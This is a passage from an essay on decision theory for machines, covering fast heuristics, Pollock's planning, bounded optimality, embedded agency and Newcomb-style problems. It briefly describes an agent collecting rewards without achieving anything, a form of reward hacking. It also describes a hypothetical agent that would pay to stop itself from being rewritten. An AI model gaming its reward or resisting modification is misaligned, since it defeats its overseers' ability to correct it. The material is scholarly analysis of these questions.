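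where R and W count the right and wrong answers the cue gives in pairs where only one of the cities has it. The football cue has a validity of 0.87, because the city with the team is the larger one in 87% of such pairs. Being the national capital has a validity of 1, having hosted an exposition 0.91, and having a university 0.71. The procedure has four steps:

1. If the agent has heard of only one of the cities, it chooses that one. If it has heard of neither, it guesses.
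2. If it has heard of both, it looks up the cue with the highest validity.
3. If it knows that one city has the cue and doesn't know this of the other, it chooses the first city and stops.
4. Otherwise it moves on to the next cue, and guesses if it runs out of cues.

Suppose a woman has heard of both Munich and Heidelberg. She knows that neither is the capital, and she doesn't know whether either has hosted an exposition. She knows that Munich has a team in the top league and Heidelberg doesn't, so she chooses Munich. She never considers Heidelberg's university, so nothing she knows about it could change her answer.

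Gigerenzer and Goldstein tested Take the Best on all 3,403 pairs of the 83 German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants. They simulated people with varying knowledge of the cities and compared the rule with several methods that use every cue, including multiple regression, which gives each cue the weight that best fits the data. On average, Take the Best was right in 65.8% of pairs and regression in 65.7%. Take the Best looked up about six pieces of information per pair, out of a possible 20.

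Much of that score comes from the first step. In a survey of 26 Chicago students, the cities they had heard of were larger than the ones they hadn't in about 80% of comparisons. Someone who has heard of half the cities and knows nothing else about them will recognise exactly one city in about half the pairs. She will be right in 80% of those and in half of the rest, where she has to guess, which gives

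0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.65.

If she then learned only the names of all the other cities, she would have to guess every time, and her score would drop to 50%.

### Fitting and predicting

The regression in that test had access to the populations of all 83 cities, so the test did not show how well either method would predict something new. Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein ran a fairer comparison in 1999 on 20 problems, including house prices, professors' salaries, rainfall and school drop-out rates. The problems had between 11 and 395 objects and between 3 and 19 cues (Gigerenzer, Martignon and colleagues, 2008, *One-Reason Decision Making*). Each method learned from half the objects in a problem and then judged pairs from the other half. *Simple heuristics* (Todd and Gigerenzer, 2000) gives the averages.

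| Method | Cues looked up | Right on the data it learned from | Right on new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the Best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |
| Minimalist (tries cues in random order) | 2.2 | 69% | 65% |
| Counting cues for and against | 7.7 | 73% | 69% |
| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |

Regression fitted the known data best but lost nine points on new data, while Take the Best lost four. Regression estimates a weight for every cue and adjusts for the correlations between them. With few objects to learn from, it overfits, meaning that some of the patterns it picks up are accidental. Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009) argue in *Homo Heuristicus* that simple rules therefore do more than save the effort of careful calculation. Even if gathering information and computing took no effort, an agent could do worse by using more information and computation.

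Take the Best does well when the best cue matters much more than the others. Suppose the correct weights for three cues are 4, 2 and 1. A city with only the first cue scores 4 and a city with only the other two scores 3, so adding up the weights gives the same answer as stopping at the first cue. If the weights were 3, 2 and 2, the second city would score higher, by 4 to 3, and Take the Best would choose wrongly. Gigerenzer and colleagues found that in four of the 20 problems each weight was larger than all the later ones put together. They note that in such cases no weighted sum of the cues can predict better than Take the Best.

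They also report that Take the Best came, on average, within three percentage points of the accuracy of a Bayesian network that estimated the important dependencies between cues. That is impressive for so simple a rule, but the network was still more accurate. The results count against using ordinary regression on small samples, a method that a Bayesian would not necessarily choose.

### Heuristics as strong assumptions

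Parpart, Jones and Love argue in *Heuristics as a special case of Bayesian Inference* that heuristics and Bayesian inference are compatible. They built Bayesian models whose priors, the credences held before seeing the data, favour environments where simple rules succeed. They proved that as these priors become more extreme, the models turn into Take the Best, or into tallying, which counts the cues in each option's favour.

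The idea is easiest to see with a single weight. Suppose that the heuristic gives a cue a weight of 1, while n observations suggest a weight of 3. In the simplest case the Bayesian estimate is

(3n + 1λ) / (n + λ),

where λ is the strength of the prior, measured as a number of imaginary observations. With λ = 10, ten real observations give an estimate of 2 and ninety give 2.8. If λ is infinite, the estimate stays at 1 however much data comes in. An agent with an infinite λ is following the heuristic, and it can never find out that the heuristic is wrong.

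On this account, a heuristic does better on small samples because its built-in assumption is roughly right and there are too few data to improve on it. A designer could keep that advantage without making the rule permanent. *Robust priors for regularized regression* (2020) describes models that use tallying and Take the Best as priors of finite strength, so the heuristic guides predictions when data are scarce and has less influence as they accumulate. Whether the heuristic is a fixed rule or a prior, the designer has to choose an assumption that suits the environment, and a bad choice would make the predictions worse.

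### What a heuristic has to know

Shaffer recommended these heuristics because they involve no deliberative counterfactuals. That is true in the German cities task, but only because the agent isn't choosing an act. It judges which of two cities is larger, and its answer doesn't affect either city.

In one of the 20 problems, the task was to say which of two American cities had the higher rate of homelessness. The most valid cue, at 0.90, was whether the city had rent control. A newspaper can use this cue to guess where homelessness is worst without knowing why it works. But a mayor deciding whether to abolish rent control is in the same position as the man at the bar. She needs to know whether rent control causes homelessness, and the cue's validity doesn't show that. Rent control might create homelessness, or cities where housing was already scarce might have been more likely to adopt it.

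The heuristics also need more knowledge than Shaffer suggests. He points out that an agent can use Minimalist or Take the Last without knowing the cues' validities. But an agent using either rule must know which way each cue points, such as whether having a football team is a sign of a large city or a small one. Shaffer also expects agents to learn the validities from their past successes, but Take the Last does not do this. As Gigerenzer and Goldstein describe it, the rule starts with whichever cue settled the previous question, whether or not the answer was right. To learn validities, an agent needs some source of correct answers.

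Shaffer would have done better to use an example in which the agent acts. A fielder can catch a high ball by fixing his gaze on it and adjusting his running speed to keep the angle of his gaze constant. Gigerenzer and Brighton point out that he can ignore the ball's speed and spin, wind and air resistance, and still end up where it lands. A robot could follow this rule without a model of how balls fly. But the rule works because of how balls fly and how running changes the angle, and its designer has to know this or discover it by trial.

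Similarly, a robot making an omelet could follow the rule "break a doubtful egg into a saucer, add it if it is good and throw it away if it is rotten" without considering any counterfactuals, but the rule is a good one only if a rotten egg would have spoiled the omelet. With the reworked utilities for Shaffer's example and even odds, the rule scores 4.25 under the ordinary laws. Under the odd laws, where good eggs ruin the omelet, it scores −0.5 with a good egg and 3.5 with a rotten one, an average of 1.5. The robot would then do better to throw every egg away unseen, which scores 3.5.

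Shaffer accepts that each heuristic works only in certain environments and says that builders must find the right one for theirs. People seem able to do this with practice. Gigerenzer and colleagues describe an experiment by Jörg Rieskamp and Philipp Otto in which participants judged which of two companies was more creditworthy. Participants' choices came to match Take the Best more often when it gave the right answer about 90% of the time, and less often when a weighted sum of the cues was usually right instead. They could adapt because the experimenters told them the right answer after each choice.

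### Pollock's objection to best plans

Pollock had more ambitious agents in mind, such as a rover exploring an unknown planet. He worked for years on OSCAR, a program meant to form beliefs, like or dislike its situation, and make plans to improve it. Hitchcock (1999), in *John L. Pollock's theory of rationality*, describes it as an attempt to build a person. OSCAR was meant to rely partly on quick, inflexible routines, since an agent that had to reason about whether to pull its hand off a hot stove would be badly burned. Slower reasoning would handle unfamiliar situations and correct the routines when they went wrong.

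Savage's theorem assumes a person who can rank any two acts. In his 2006 book *Thinking about Acting*, Pollock argued that no real agent could store a ranking of everything it might have to compare. An agent that describes situations by 300 features, each present or absent, can distinguish 2³⁰⁰ of them, or about 10⁹⁰, far more than the 10⁷⁸ elementary particles that Pollock estimates, in *Against Optimality*, are in the universe. But the agent can store a value for each feature and add up the values of the features a situation has. Pollock allows an agent to assume that the value of a feature doesn't depend on the others unless it has a reason to think so, as when a second copy of a document may be worth nothing to someone who already has one.

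He also denies that an agent can choose among plans simply by picking the one with the highest expected utility. Suppose an office robot has to copy a document and deliver it to either of two offices. Delivery is worth 10, and the trip costs 2 to office 1 and 4 to office 2, so the plans are worth 8 and 6. But the robot could also deliver to office 2 and then recharge its battery. If recharging is worth 5, this plan is worth 11 and beats the plan for office 1. Adding recharging to the plan for office 1 raises its value to 13, but the plan for office 2 could then be extended with another errand. A robot that adopts a plan only when no competing plan is worth more may never adopt one.

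Comparing only complete plans for the rest of the robot's life would remedy this, since nobody can add anything to such plans, but it is impractical. Savage had already called such plans ridiculous for people, and by Pollock's arithmetic a robot's plan would have to cover all 10⁹⁰ situations. Engineers can instead mark off a small problem, such as one delivery, and find the best policy for that, but Pollock replies that this policy may not be part of the best policy for a larger problem.

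### Locally global planning

Pollock's alternative is to judge each new plan by what it adds to the plans the agent has already adopted. He calls the combination of these the master plan, M, and defines the marginal expected value of a change C as

MEV(C, M) = EV(M with the change) − EV(M).

The change is rational if this number is positive. Pollock calls the method locally global planning because the agent makes small plans but judges them by their effect on the whole.

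Suppose the robot has already planned to recharge, and its master plan is worth 5. If the errands don't affect each other, adding the delivery to office 1 raises this to 13, a gain of 8, and adding the delivery to office 2 raises it to 11, a gain of 6. But if the charger is next to office 2, so that combining the two trips saves 3, adding office 2 raises the total to 14, a gain of 9. The robot should then choose office 2, even though the delivery to office 1 is worth more on its own.

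If the robot doesn't notice where the charger is until after it has adopted the plan for office 1, it can still raise the value of its master plan from 13 to 14 by dropping office 1 and adding office 2. One of Simon's satisficers would keep the first plan if it was good enough, whereas Pollock's robot acts on a good plan when it has to but keeps looking for a better one.

The method replaces an impossible comparison with one that a program could attempt. The agent must still work out what each plan would bring about, and checking a new plan against everything in a large master plan could take a long time. Pollock therefore lets the agent assume that one thing doesn't cause another unless it has reason to think otherwise. The monkey's planner relied on a similar default, and Pollock's agent could miss side effects in the same way.

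Pollock had not built such a planner when he wrote *Against Optimality*, and he warned against doing so before the theory was ready. He offered a puzzle to show what existing planners lacked. A table holds 300 blocks, half of which are likely to be greasy. Pushing a block's button costs $2 and makes a robot arm try to remove the block. Each block removed earns $100. The arm always succeeds with a clean block but only one time in ten with a greasy one. The agent has 300 pushes, and before each new push it can pay $1 to see which blocks are left.

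A first push on any block is worth 0.55 × 100 − 2 = $53. A block that stays put must be greasy, so a second push on it is worth only 0.1 × 100 − 2 = $8. The best plan is therefore to push every button once and never look. Pollock says that everyone he asked found this plan quickly, but none of the planners he surveyed could. A policy covering every state of belief the agent might reach would need more than 10⁷⁴⁴ entries. The puzzle supports his complaint about how much computation general methods need, but not his claim that there is usually no best plan outside toy problems, since there is one here.

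Hitchcock, who is mostly sympathetic, objects to a different part of the design. In Pollock's 1995 version of the theory, an agent acts on its strongest present desire. Hitchcock imagines someone who has to ration food or water to survive. She may have a strong desire to drink now and only a weak desire to wait. Pollock seems to assume that a fully rational agent would lose the stronger desire on seeing that it is better to wait. Hitchcock thinks it would also be rational to keep the desire and override it. This is a practical choice for a designer, because if a machine's desires can prevail over its plans, it needs some way to prevent that.

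### The cost of thinking

Pollock's principle specifies which changes the robot should make, but not how long it should keep looking for them. Horvitz treated that question as a decision in its own right in his 1987 paper, *Reasoning about Beliefs and Actions under Computational Resource Constraints*. He defined the net value of a computation as the expected improvement in the decision, minus the cost of the delay and any other cost of computing.

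Suppose a program is advising a doctor in an emergency, and acting at once has an expected utility of 80. One minute of calculation would raise this to 90, two minutes to 94 and three minutes to 95, but each minute of delay harms the patient, which reduces the utility by 3. The four options are therefore worth 80, 87, 88 and 86, so the program should stop after two minutes, although a third would still improve its diagnosis. If each minute of delay reduced the utility by 12, the program should answer immediately. Horvitz concluded that a heuristic can have a higher expected utility than a complete analysis, and that a shortage of time could turn "the strictest formalists into admirers of heuristics".

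Methods that produce a rough answer early and then refine it are therefore useful. Some programs, for example, calculate upper and lower limits on a probability and bring them closer together over time. If a treatment is worthwhile whenever the probability of a disease is above 0.5, and the program has already narrowed that probability to between 0.6 and 0.8, calculating the exact figure is a waste of time. Horvitz also suggested storing answers to urgent or common problems in advance, which would give a program something like OSCAR's quick routines.

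Gigerenzer's school doesn't accept this as an account of heuristics. Todd and Gigerenzer call it optimisation under constraints and object that finding the best moment to stop can take more knowledge and calculation than the original problem. Russell and Subramanian had raised a similar difficulty five years earlier. In the emergency example, somebody had already worked out the value of each extra minute. If the program has to do that itself, the patient has to wait for that calculation too.

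### Choosing the program

The solution given by Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, is to stop asking for the best act, or the best amount of thought before each act, and to ask for the best program. They contrast this with the standard that they think most AI research had followed, under which a program only has to reach the right answer eventually. A chess program could meet that standard and take 10⁵⁰ times too long over its move. Their own standard, bounded optimality, takes the computer as given. If L is the set of programs that can run on a machine M, and V is how well a program does on M in an environment E, the designer should choose

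l* = argmax over l in L of V(l, M, E).

V can be an expected utility, but the program doesn't have to calculate it. Imagine a bakery robot that inspects eggs on a conveyor belt, where half the eggs are rotten and one arrives every two seconds. One program applies a fixed rule to the reading from a smell sensor, takes a second and is right about 95% of the eggs. Another calculates the expected utility of keeping each egg, takes three seconds and is right about 99% of the eggs it inspects. It has time for only two eggs in every three, and the rest go into the batter unchecked, so it deals correctly with

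2/3 × 0.99 + 1/3 × 0.5 = 0.83

of all the eggs. The designer should install the fixed rule. If the belt slowed to one egg every three seconds, or the robot had a processor twice as fast, the program that calculates would be right about 99% of the eggs and she should install that instead.

This lets a designer use Take the Best without giving up expected utility. She could install it on a slow machine because she had worked out that it would do better there than the alternatives. Russell and Subramanian think Simon's followers lacked such a framework. These followers could calculate the best aspiration level for certain problems, but they did not compare agents with different structures.

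Bounded optimality is also demanding, because somebody has to search the set of programs for the best one. Russell and Subramanian found provably best designs only for a simple class of machines, which they illustrated with an automated mail sorter. They also proposed a weaker standard, because the best program for one machine may not be the best for a slightly different one. Roughly, a program meets this standard if it would do as well as any rival when run on a machine that is faster than the rival's by some fixed factor.

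The designer needs the causal knowledge that the robot can do without. Russell and Subramanian define an environment partly by a transition function, which gives the next state of the world for each state and act. In the bakery, this function has to include what a rotten egg does to the batter. The fixed rule scored 95% because rotten eggs spoil the batter. In Shaffer's world, where good eggs spoil it instead, the same program on the same machine would be right about only 5% of the eggs.

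A designer who isn't sure how the environment works can score each program in every environment she considers possible and average its scores, weighted by her credences. This is the same kind of calculation the cook made when she weighed the ordinary laws against the odd ones, but the designer has more time and a faster computer. She still has to decide which environments to include and what to describe in each. Horvitz noted that the axioms of probability and utility don't address these choices, and that in many projects engineers simply asked experts to list everything relevant.

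## The case that decision theory is unfinished for a machine that is part of its world

The completed formula fails if the laws and the state already determine the agent's act. A deterministic program can be in this position even without a complete description of the world, because its code and inputs alone fix its output, and it may be able to read its own code. The problem is therefore less remote for a kitchen robot than it seemed. Researchers who study embedded agents think decision theory has not explained what "if I acted otherwise" means for such a program, and knowing every causal fact about eggs would not settle this.

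### A player outside the game

In 2000, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter published AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent that learns to act in any computable environment. He brought it up on a mailing list in April 2002, and Wei Dai (2002) replied the next day in *Re: decision theory papers*. Dai described the agent and the environment as two computers exchanging messages. The environment's computer calculates the rewards, so an agent smarter than that calculation could collect rewards without achieving anything, much as drug abusers do. Dai wanted to move the evaluation into the agent. Its goals would then have to concern the environment's internal state, including things the agent would never observe, such as events after its death. He thought this would be very difficult because there was little theory about the internal states of algorithms.

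Dai asked where to put the agent's goals, but kept the agent itself on a separate computer. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) asks what happens when the agent is part of the world too. It contrasts Alexei, who is playing a video game, with Emmy, who lives in the world she acts on. For Alexei, the game is a function from button presses to pictures, and he can compare the results of different presses. Emmy has no such function to maximise, because her choice is another fact about her environment and only one of her options will happen. Savage's definition of an act, as a function from states to outcomes, puts every agent in Alexei's position. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) similarly describes Hutter's own model, AIXI, as a "Cartesian dualist" that believes it is interacting with its environment from outside.

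### Blackmail and twins

In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) want a precise procedure that takes a description of an environment and of an agent within it, and identifies the best action available to that agent. The procedure would serve as a definition, so no computer would have to run it. They want this definition because they doubt that people who can't say what the best decision is in theory are ready to design methods for finding it in practice.

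The evidential rule divides by the probability of the act. If the description is accurate enough to show that the agent won't perform the act, that probability is zero and the result is undefined. A little randomness makes the division possible but can give silly answers. Suppose the agent would take the better option only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. If it takes that option, it is probably broken, so the rule rates the option poorly.

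Soares and Fallenstein also show how someone could exploit an evidential agent. An agent that trades shares has a credence of 0.4% in a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher, who can predict the agent perfectly, finds out whether there is a scandal. He asks for $100 million only if there is no scandal and the agent will pay, or there is one and the agent will refuse, and his message explains all this. Once the agent has the message, paying is a sign that there is no scandal, so the evidential rule favours losing 100 million over losing 150 million. But the payment can't prevent a scandal. In millions of dollars, an agent that would pay loses on average

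0.996 × 100 + 0.004 × 150 = 100.2,

while an agent that would refuse loses 0.004 × 150 = 0.6.

Causal decision theory gets this right, for the same reason that it let the man at the bar have his drink. Soares and Fallenstein object that the theory is underspecified, because Pearl's method sets a single node for the act, but a real machine's act comes from many transistors, and some calculations might overheat them. They also think the theory goes wrong when other agents run the same program. Suppose two identical programs each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. If the other program cooperates with probability p, cooperating is worth 2p and defecting is worth 2p + 1, so a causal agent defects. Its twin does the same, and each gets 1 instead of 2. Many decision theorists accept this result,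 since neither program's choice affects the other's.

A capable machine would not necessarily repair its own decision rule. A causal agent that expects to face a copy of itself that has not yet been made would rewrite itself to cooperate, but it would not protect itself against predictions based on its old code. Suppose a blackmailer has that code and can release a virus that will cost him and the agent $150 million each unless the agent pays him $100 million. He will release it only if he is confident that the agent will pay. The agent sees no causal link between rewriting itself now and what he infers from the old code, so it stays willing to pay. If it is sure that he will release the virus anyway, it would even spend $49 million to stop someone from rewriting it to refuse.

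### Five dollars or ten

Demski and Garrabrant imagine a simpler problem, in which an agent can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill and wants only money. The agent knows its own code and the code of its universe, which pays out whichever bill the agent takes. It looks for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the 5, I get x, and if I take the 10, I get y". If it finds one in which x is greater than y, it takes the 5. Otherwise it takes the 10.

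If the search is long enough, this agent takes the 5. The argument uses Löb's theorem: a formal system that can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P. Let P be "if the agent takes the 5, it gets 5, and if it takes the 10, it gets 0".

1. Suppose P is provable. The agent finds the proof and takes the 5, because 5 is more than 0.
2. It gets 5, so the first half of P is true.
3. It doesn't take the 10. In formal logic, "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false, so the second half of P is true as well.
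4. So if P is provable, P is true, and the formal system can prove this.
5. By Löb's theorem, P is provable. The agent therefore finds the proof and takes the 5.

Every step is valid, and the agent's conclusion is true in the logician's sense of "if". The agent loses five dollars because it relied on that conclusion when it needed to know what *would* happen if it took the 10. Nearest-possible-world accounts of counterfactuals offer little help, because there is no possible world in which the code returns 10. A logical counterfactual is a statement about what would follow if a program returned something it provably doesn't return.

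The example may seem unfair because this agent takes the 5 whenever its search succeeds, but other designs can fail too. An agent that acts on the shortest proof about both bills would take the 10 here, but if the universe's code were harder to predict, the shortest proof might be a spurious one like P. Uncertainty about which problem it faces doesn't reliably help either, because an agent that is 95% sure it faces this one can go through the same reasoning for the case in which it does.

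Another remedy is to make the agent try each act occasionally, at moments it can't predict, so that it learns from experience that taking the 10 yields 10. Demski and Garrabrant think this works in many cases, but the agent learns only what happens when it acts out of character. Suppose the agent wants a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its code. A rare, random theft might barely hurt its chances, but it would not get the job if its policy were to steal.

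### Choosing a policy or an output

Soares and Fallenstein see more promise in two ideas that Dai combined in 2009 as updateless decision theory. One is to follow the policy that would have looked best before the agent observed anything. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate this with a card game. Alice draws a high or a low card and may show it to Bob, who then states his probability p that it is high. Alice loses p² dollars. She loses nothing by showing a low card. But if she always shows low cards, Bob will know that a hidden card is high, and she will lose a dollar each time she draws one, which averages 50 cents a game. Never showing a card costs her 25 cents a game, so an updateless agent hides even a low card.

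Dai's other idea is that the agent should choose the output of its algorithm everywhere that algorithm runs. Two identical programs then either both cooperate and get 2, or both defect and get 1, so they cooperate. In Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), the agent's utility depends on how the programs that make up the world run, which is the kind of goal he had asked for in 2002. For each possible output, the agent uses its "mathematical intuition" to assign probabilities to the ways those programs might run. Those probabilities are the logical counterfactuals, so a builder would still need a method for finding them.

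Soares and Fallenstein describe a version that replaces intuition with proof. The agent goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst and adopts the first policy it can prove leads to one of them. In the virus case, it starts with the best outcome, which is losing nothing. It can prove that if its algorithm refuses to pay, the blackmailer will predict this and not release the virus, so it refuses.

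This agent also takes the 10. If it could prove that it wouldn't take the 5, then "if I take the 5, I get 10" would be vacuously true, and the agent would take the 5, contradicting the proof. If arithmetic is consistent, no such proof exists. But the agent has to determine whether proofs exist, which no computer can always do, and it can't handle outcomes that are merely probable. It also gives absurd answers about other programs. If a program always returns "low", the agent can prove that it never returns "medium" and conclude that "medium" would have led to the best possible result.

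A good predictor can even do worse than a bad one. Two players each write a number from 0 to 10 and receive that many dollars, unless the numbers add up to more than 10, in which case they get nothing. A person who has heard that the updateless agent predicts well writes 9, and the agent foresees this and writes 1.

The updateless approach also requires the agent's earlier self to have foreseen every situation. Demski and Garrabrant point out that a realistic agent has to think of new possibilities as it goes along, so its earlier self can't make all its decisions. For example, a cook who has never thought of hard-boiled eggs can't have decided in advance when to make them.

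### The same facts, different machines

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) expresses these rival theories in one notation. Its main example is Newcomb's problem. An agent can take an opaque box alone or with a clear box containing $1,000. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has put $1 million in the opaque box if and only if he expected the agent to take that box alone.

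A mechanised causal graph gives each variable an extra node for the mechanism that determines how it responds to its causes. For the agent's act, this node is its policy. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor relied on what he knew about the policy, so arrows lead from the policy to the act and, through the prediction, to the money. An agent that observes its own act learns about its policy, and so about the million. If it sets the act by intervention, it cuts the link to the policy and learns nothing about the million. If it sets the policy, both the act and the prediction change.

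MacDermott and colleagues test six theories on this problem, on the dilemma of the identical programs, and on a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are clear. In that version, the predictor fills the second box if he expects the agent to take only that box after seeing it full. In the table, U is utility, a is the act, π is the policy and x is what the agent has observed. In a logical graph, arrows also show how the outputs of identical programs depend on each other.

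| Theory | Quantity maximised | Newcomb | Clear boxes | Identical programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential | E[U given a, x] | one box | both | cooperate |
| Causal | E[U given do(a), x] | both | both | defect |
| Updateless evidential | E[U given π] | one box | one box | cooperate |
| Updateless causal | E[U given do(π)] | one box | one box | defect |
| Functional | E[U given do(π)], logical graph | one box | one box | cooperate |
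| Updateful functional | E[U given do(a), x], logical graph | one box | both | cooperate |

The choice of quantity can greatly change how much an agent earns. With clear boxes, an agent that takes both whenever the second is full will usually find it empty and averages $11,000, while an agent that takes only the second box when it is full averages $990,010. A programmer could know everything about the boxes and the predictor and still have to decide which of these agents to build. The blog post *Why Pearl helps reduce "could" and "would"* (2009) adds another option, setting the machine's physical circuitry. A machine built this way takes one box from a predictor who has scanned it, but defects against a similar program that has not scanned it.

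As with the man at the bar, records of similar agents provide enough information to apply the evidential rule. The causal rule needs experiments that assign acts at random or, in its updateless form, experiments that assign policies at random. MacDermott and colleagues admit that nobody can yet say, even in principle, how an agent using functional decision theory would learn what it needs to know. They think updateless evidential decision theory is probably an adequate substitute.

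### Rules that emerge from training

Many machines get their decision rule from training, and nobody writes it down. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021), studied learners that estimate the reward from each act and increasingly choose the act with the highest estimate. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor knows how often the learner takes one box. If that fraction is p, taking one box brings an average reward of 10p, and taking both brings 10p + 5. Overall, the learner averages

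p × 10p + (1 − p) × (10p + 5) = 5 + 5p,

so it would do best by always taking one box. But whatever p is, its records show that taking both pays 5 more, so it drifts towards taking both and ends up with 5 instead of 10.

Bell and colleagues proved that if such a learner keeps exploring and settles on a policy, the policy must be ratifiable, meaning that every act the agent takes is the best one available given that it follows that policy. But some learners never settle on a policy. Suppose an agent tries to avoid Death by choosing between two cities, and Death goes to whichever one he expects it to choose. The only ratifiable policy is to choose each city with equal probability, which a learner can't do if it nearly always takes the act with the highest estimated value.

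The result depends on the training method. A learner that stops exploring can keep choosing one box. Bell and colleagues cite work in which learners that assign values to whole policies converge on the policy with the highest evidential expected utility. Oesterheld (2019) found that when an overseer scores an agent's acts by their expected utility, the agent's behaviour depends on both its own decision theory and the one the overseer uses to calculate the scores.

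Bell and colleagues give the practical example of a self-driving car. Careful driving may look best in a trial where other drivers don't know how the car will behave that day. Once drivers learn that such cars are always careful, they may cut in front of the cars more often. Bell and colleagues expect most real situations to be only partly like this, and they studied only simple learners.

### Work since 2025

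The most direct way to embed AIXI is to have it predict its own actions the same way it predicts its observations. Wyeth and Hutter proved that this version can fail even in a trivial world where each observation repeats the agent's last action, because for some sequences of actions its predictions never settle on the right answer. In the proof, an adversary chooses the actions, so the agent might never choose such a sequence itself. Rescaling the agent's probabilities to add up to one also lets it learn any deterministic environment. Wyeth and Hutter prefer a variant whose hypotheses include worlds containing agents like itself, though it still assumes unlimited computation.

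*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) extends that variant to groups of agents. These agents predict their own actions along with everything else and treat their own choices as evidence about what similar agents will choose, so identical programs cooperate. This is progress on how an agent can have consistent beliefs about a world that contains it. But the agents follow the evidential rule, so they would presumably also pay the researcher who wrote about the scandal.

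In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built a working agent that evaluates policies by their worst case over a set of hypotheses. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the boxes hold 1 and 10, and taking one box is better than taking both if the predictor is right more than 55% of the time. The agent chose correctly at every level of accuracy. But the researchers had given it the full table of rewards and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn.

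### Whether ordinary causal models are enough

*When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) defends causal decision theory in every case it considers, and argues that a decision theory should work for actual problems without fantastic elements. It starts with a lesion that causes cancer and also makes people want to smoke. Almost everyone agrees that people with this choice should smoke if they enjoy it. The paper then changes the case so that the lesion affects a person's decision rule instead of their desires, and moves step by step to Newcomb's problem. Anyone who would take one box has to say where in this sequence the causal answer stops being right. Defenders of functional decision theory could presumably reply that it stops when the predictor starts running the agent's own algorithm.

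In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Sjölander (2026) uses the structural equations of ordinary causal inference to define the evidential and causal rules unambiguously. He judges a decision theory by how well people would do if a whole population followed it, for example as a result of an education programme.

For most machines that people build, the causal modellers have the better argument. No one is predicting how the kitchen robot will treat eggs, and Soares and Fallenstein allow that treating an act as a single node may be fine for practical purposes. An engineer who gives the five-and-ten agent a causal graph, with one node for the act and an arrow to the payoff, gets the right answer immediately. Demski and Garrabrant reply that separating the agent from the rest of the world like this is most of the work. But the engineer can usually do that work herself, because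 she is not part of the situation she is modelling. For example, if other drivers react to a car's policy, she can add a node for the policy.

The designer can even handle the case of identical programs. Her choice of code is an ordinary physical cause of what both programs do, so she should install code that cooperates. Preparing a machine to deal with agents she didn't build, whose code only partly resembles its own, is harder. Suppose another program makes the same choice as her machine 80% of the time and the opposite choice otherwise. If her machine treats the other's choice as depending on its own to that extent, cooperating is worth 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 and defecting is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4. The calculation is easy once someone supplies the 80%, but Soares and Fallenstein know of no satisfactory general way to work out such a connection from the two programs.

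## Whether decision theory was meant to guide agents at all

A missing causal link is a serious fault in a theory meant to guide choices, but it may matter less if the theory has another use. Shaffer's objection therefore depends on his premise that people created decision theory as a guide, which he supports only by asking what else it could be for. Yet earlier in the same paper he says that the theory has both descriptive and normative functions in the study of human planning, and he calls the rule of maximising expected utility a "normative extension" of a descriptive theory.

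### What the founders wanted

One of the original aims of decision theory was to guide people's choices. In *Action theory is not policy theory is not agent theory*, Cole Wyeth traces the theory to mathematicians and economists, from the 1700s to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in the 1900s, who wanted to help people win at gambling and make other choices. He adds that nobody in the 1700s was thinking about how to build an AI.

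Savage addressed his omelet example to a reader who "must decide what to do with this unbroken egg". He wrote that he would mainly use his axioms to check his own decisions for consistency. This is modest guidance, and it is of little use to a machine that has no inclinations to check yet.

Gilboa, Rouziou and Sibony (2018), in *Decision Theory Made Relevant*, recall that in the 1950s decision theory seemed to be a general-purpose theory that could both describe how people decide and recommend how they should. Its supporters expected it to give the right answer in practically every managerial situation. It hasn't, and few managers outside finance and some capital-intensive industries now make much explicit use of it.

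As the philosopher Richard Bradley says in LSE's *Decision theory with a human face interview* (2016), decision theory aims to describe both how agents make decisions and how they should make them. Gilboa notes in *Questions in Decision Theory* that researchers still ask what the field is for, more than half a century after its defining works. Shaffer is therefore right that people wanted a guide, but wrong to suggest that they could have wanted nothing else.

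### Guiding, assessing and explaining

The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez distinguishes three tasks for decision theory, which Buchak (2009) examines in a review of his *Decision Theory and Rationality*. An agent can use the theory to find the best of the acts she believes are available, given her beliefs and desires. An assessor can use it to judge whether she reasoned well and whether she set up the problem properly, which requires listing all the available acts and connecting them correctly to their outcomes. A scientist can use it to explain or predict what she does.

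Bermúdez argues that no single version of the theory can do all three. One of his examples is an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman in which a disease threatens 600 people. Most people would rather save 200 for certain than take a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. But when the same options are described in terms of deaths, most prefer the gamble to losing 400 for certain. To predict these choices, a scientist has to treat "200 saved" and "400 lost" as different outcomes, while an assessor who thinks the wording shouldn't matter has to treat them as the same.

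Another conflict concerns choices over time. Suppose a woman would most like to go to a bar tonight and stay sober, but knows that she will want to drink once she is there. An assessor who considers her whole evening might say that she should go and not drink. But she can only choose what to do now, and if she expects to give in, the practical advice is to stay at home.

Buchak finds a common source for such conflicts. An agent using decision theory as a guide can rely only on what she believes, because she can't reason from facts she doesn't know, but someone using it to assess her choice can use those facts too. This supports the weaker version of Shaffer's requirement, on which the cook needs only beliefs about what her acts would do. If she has no such beliefs, she can't fill in the table, so she can't use the theory as a guide.

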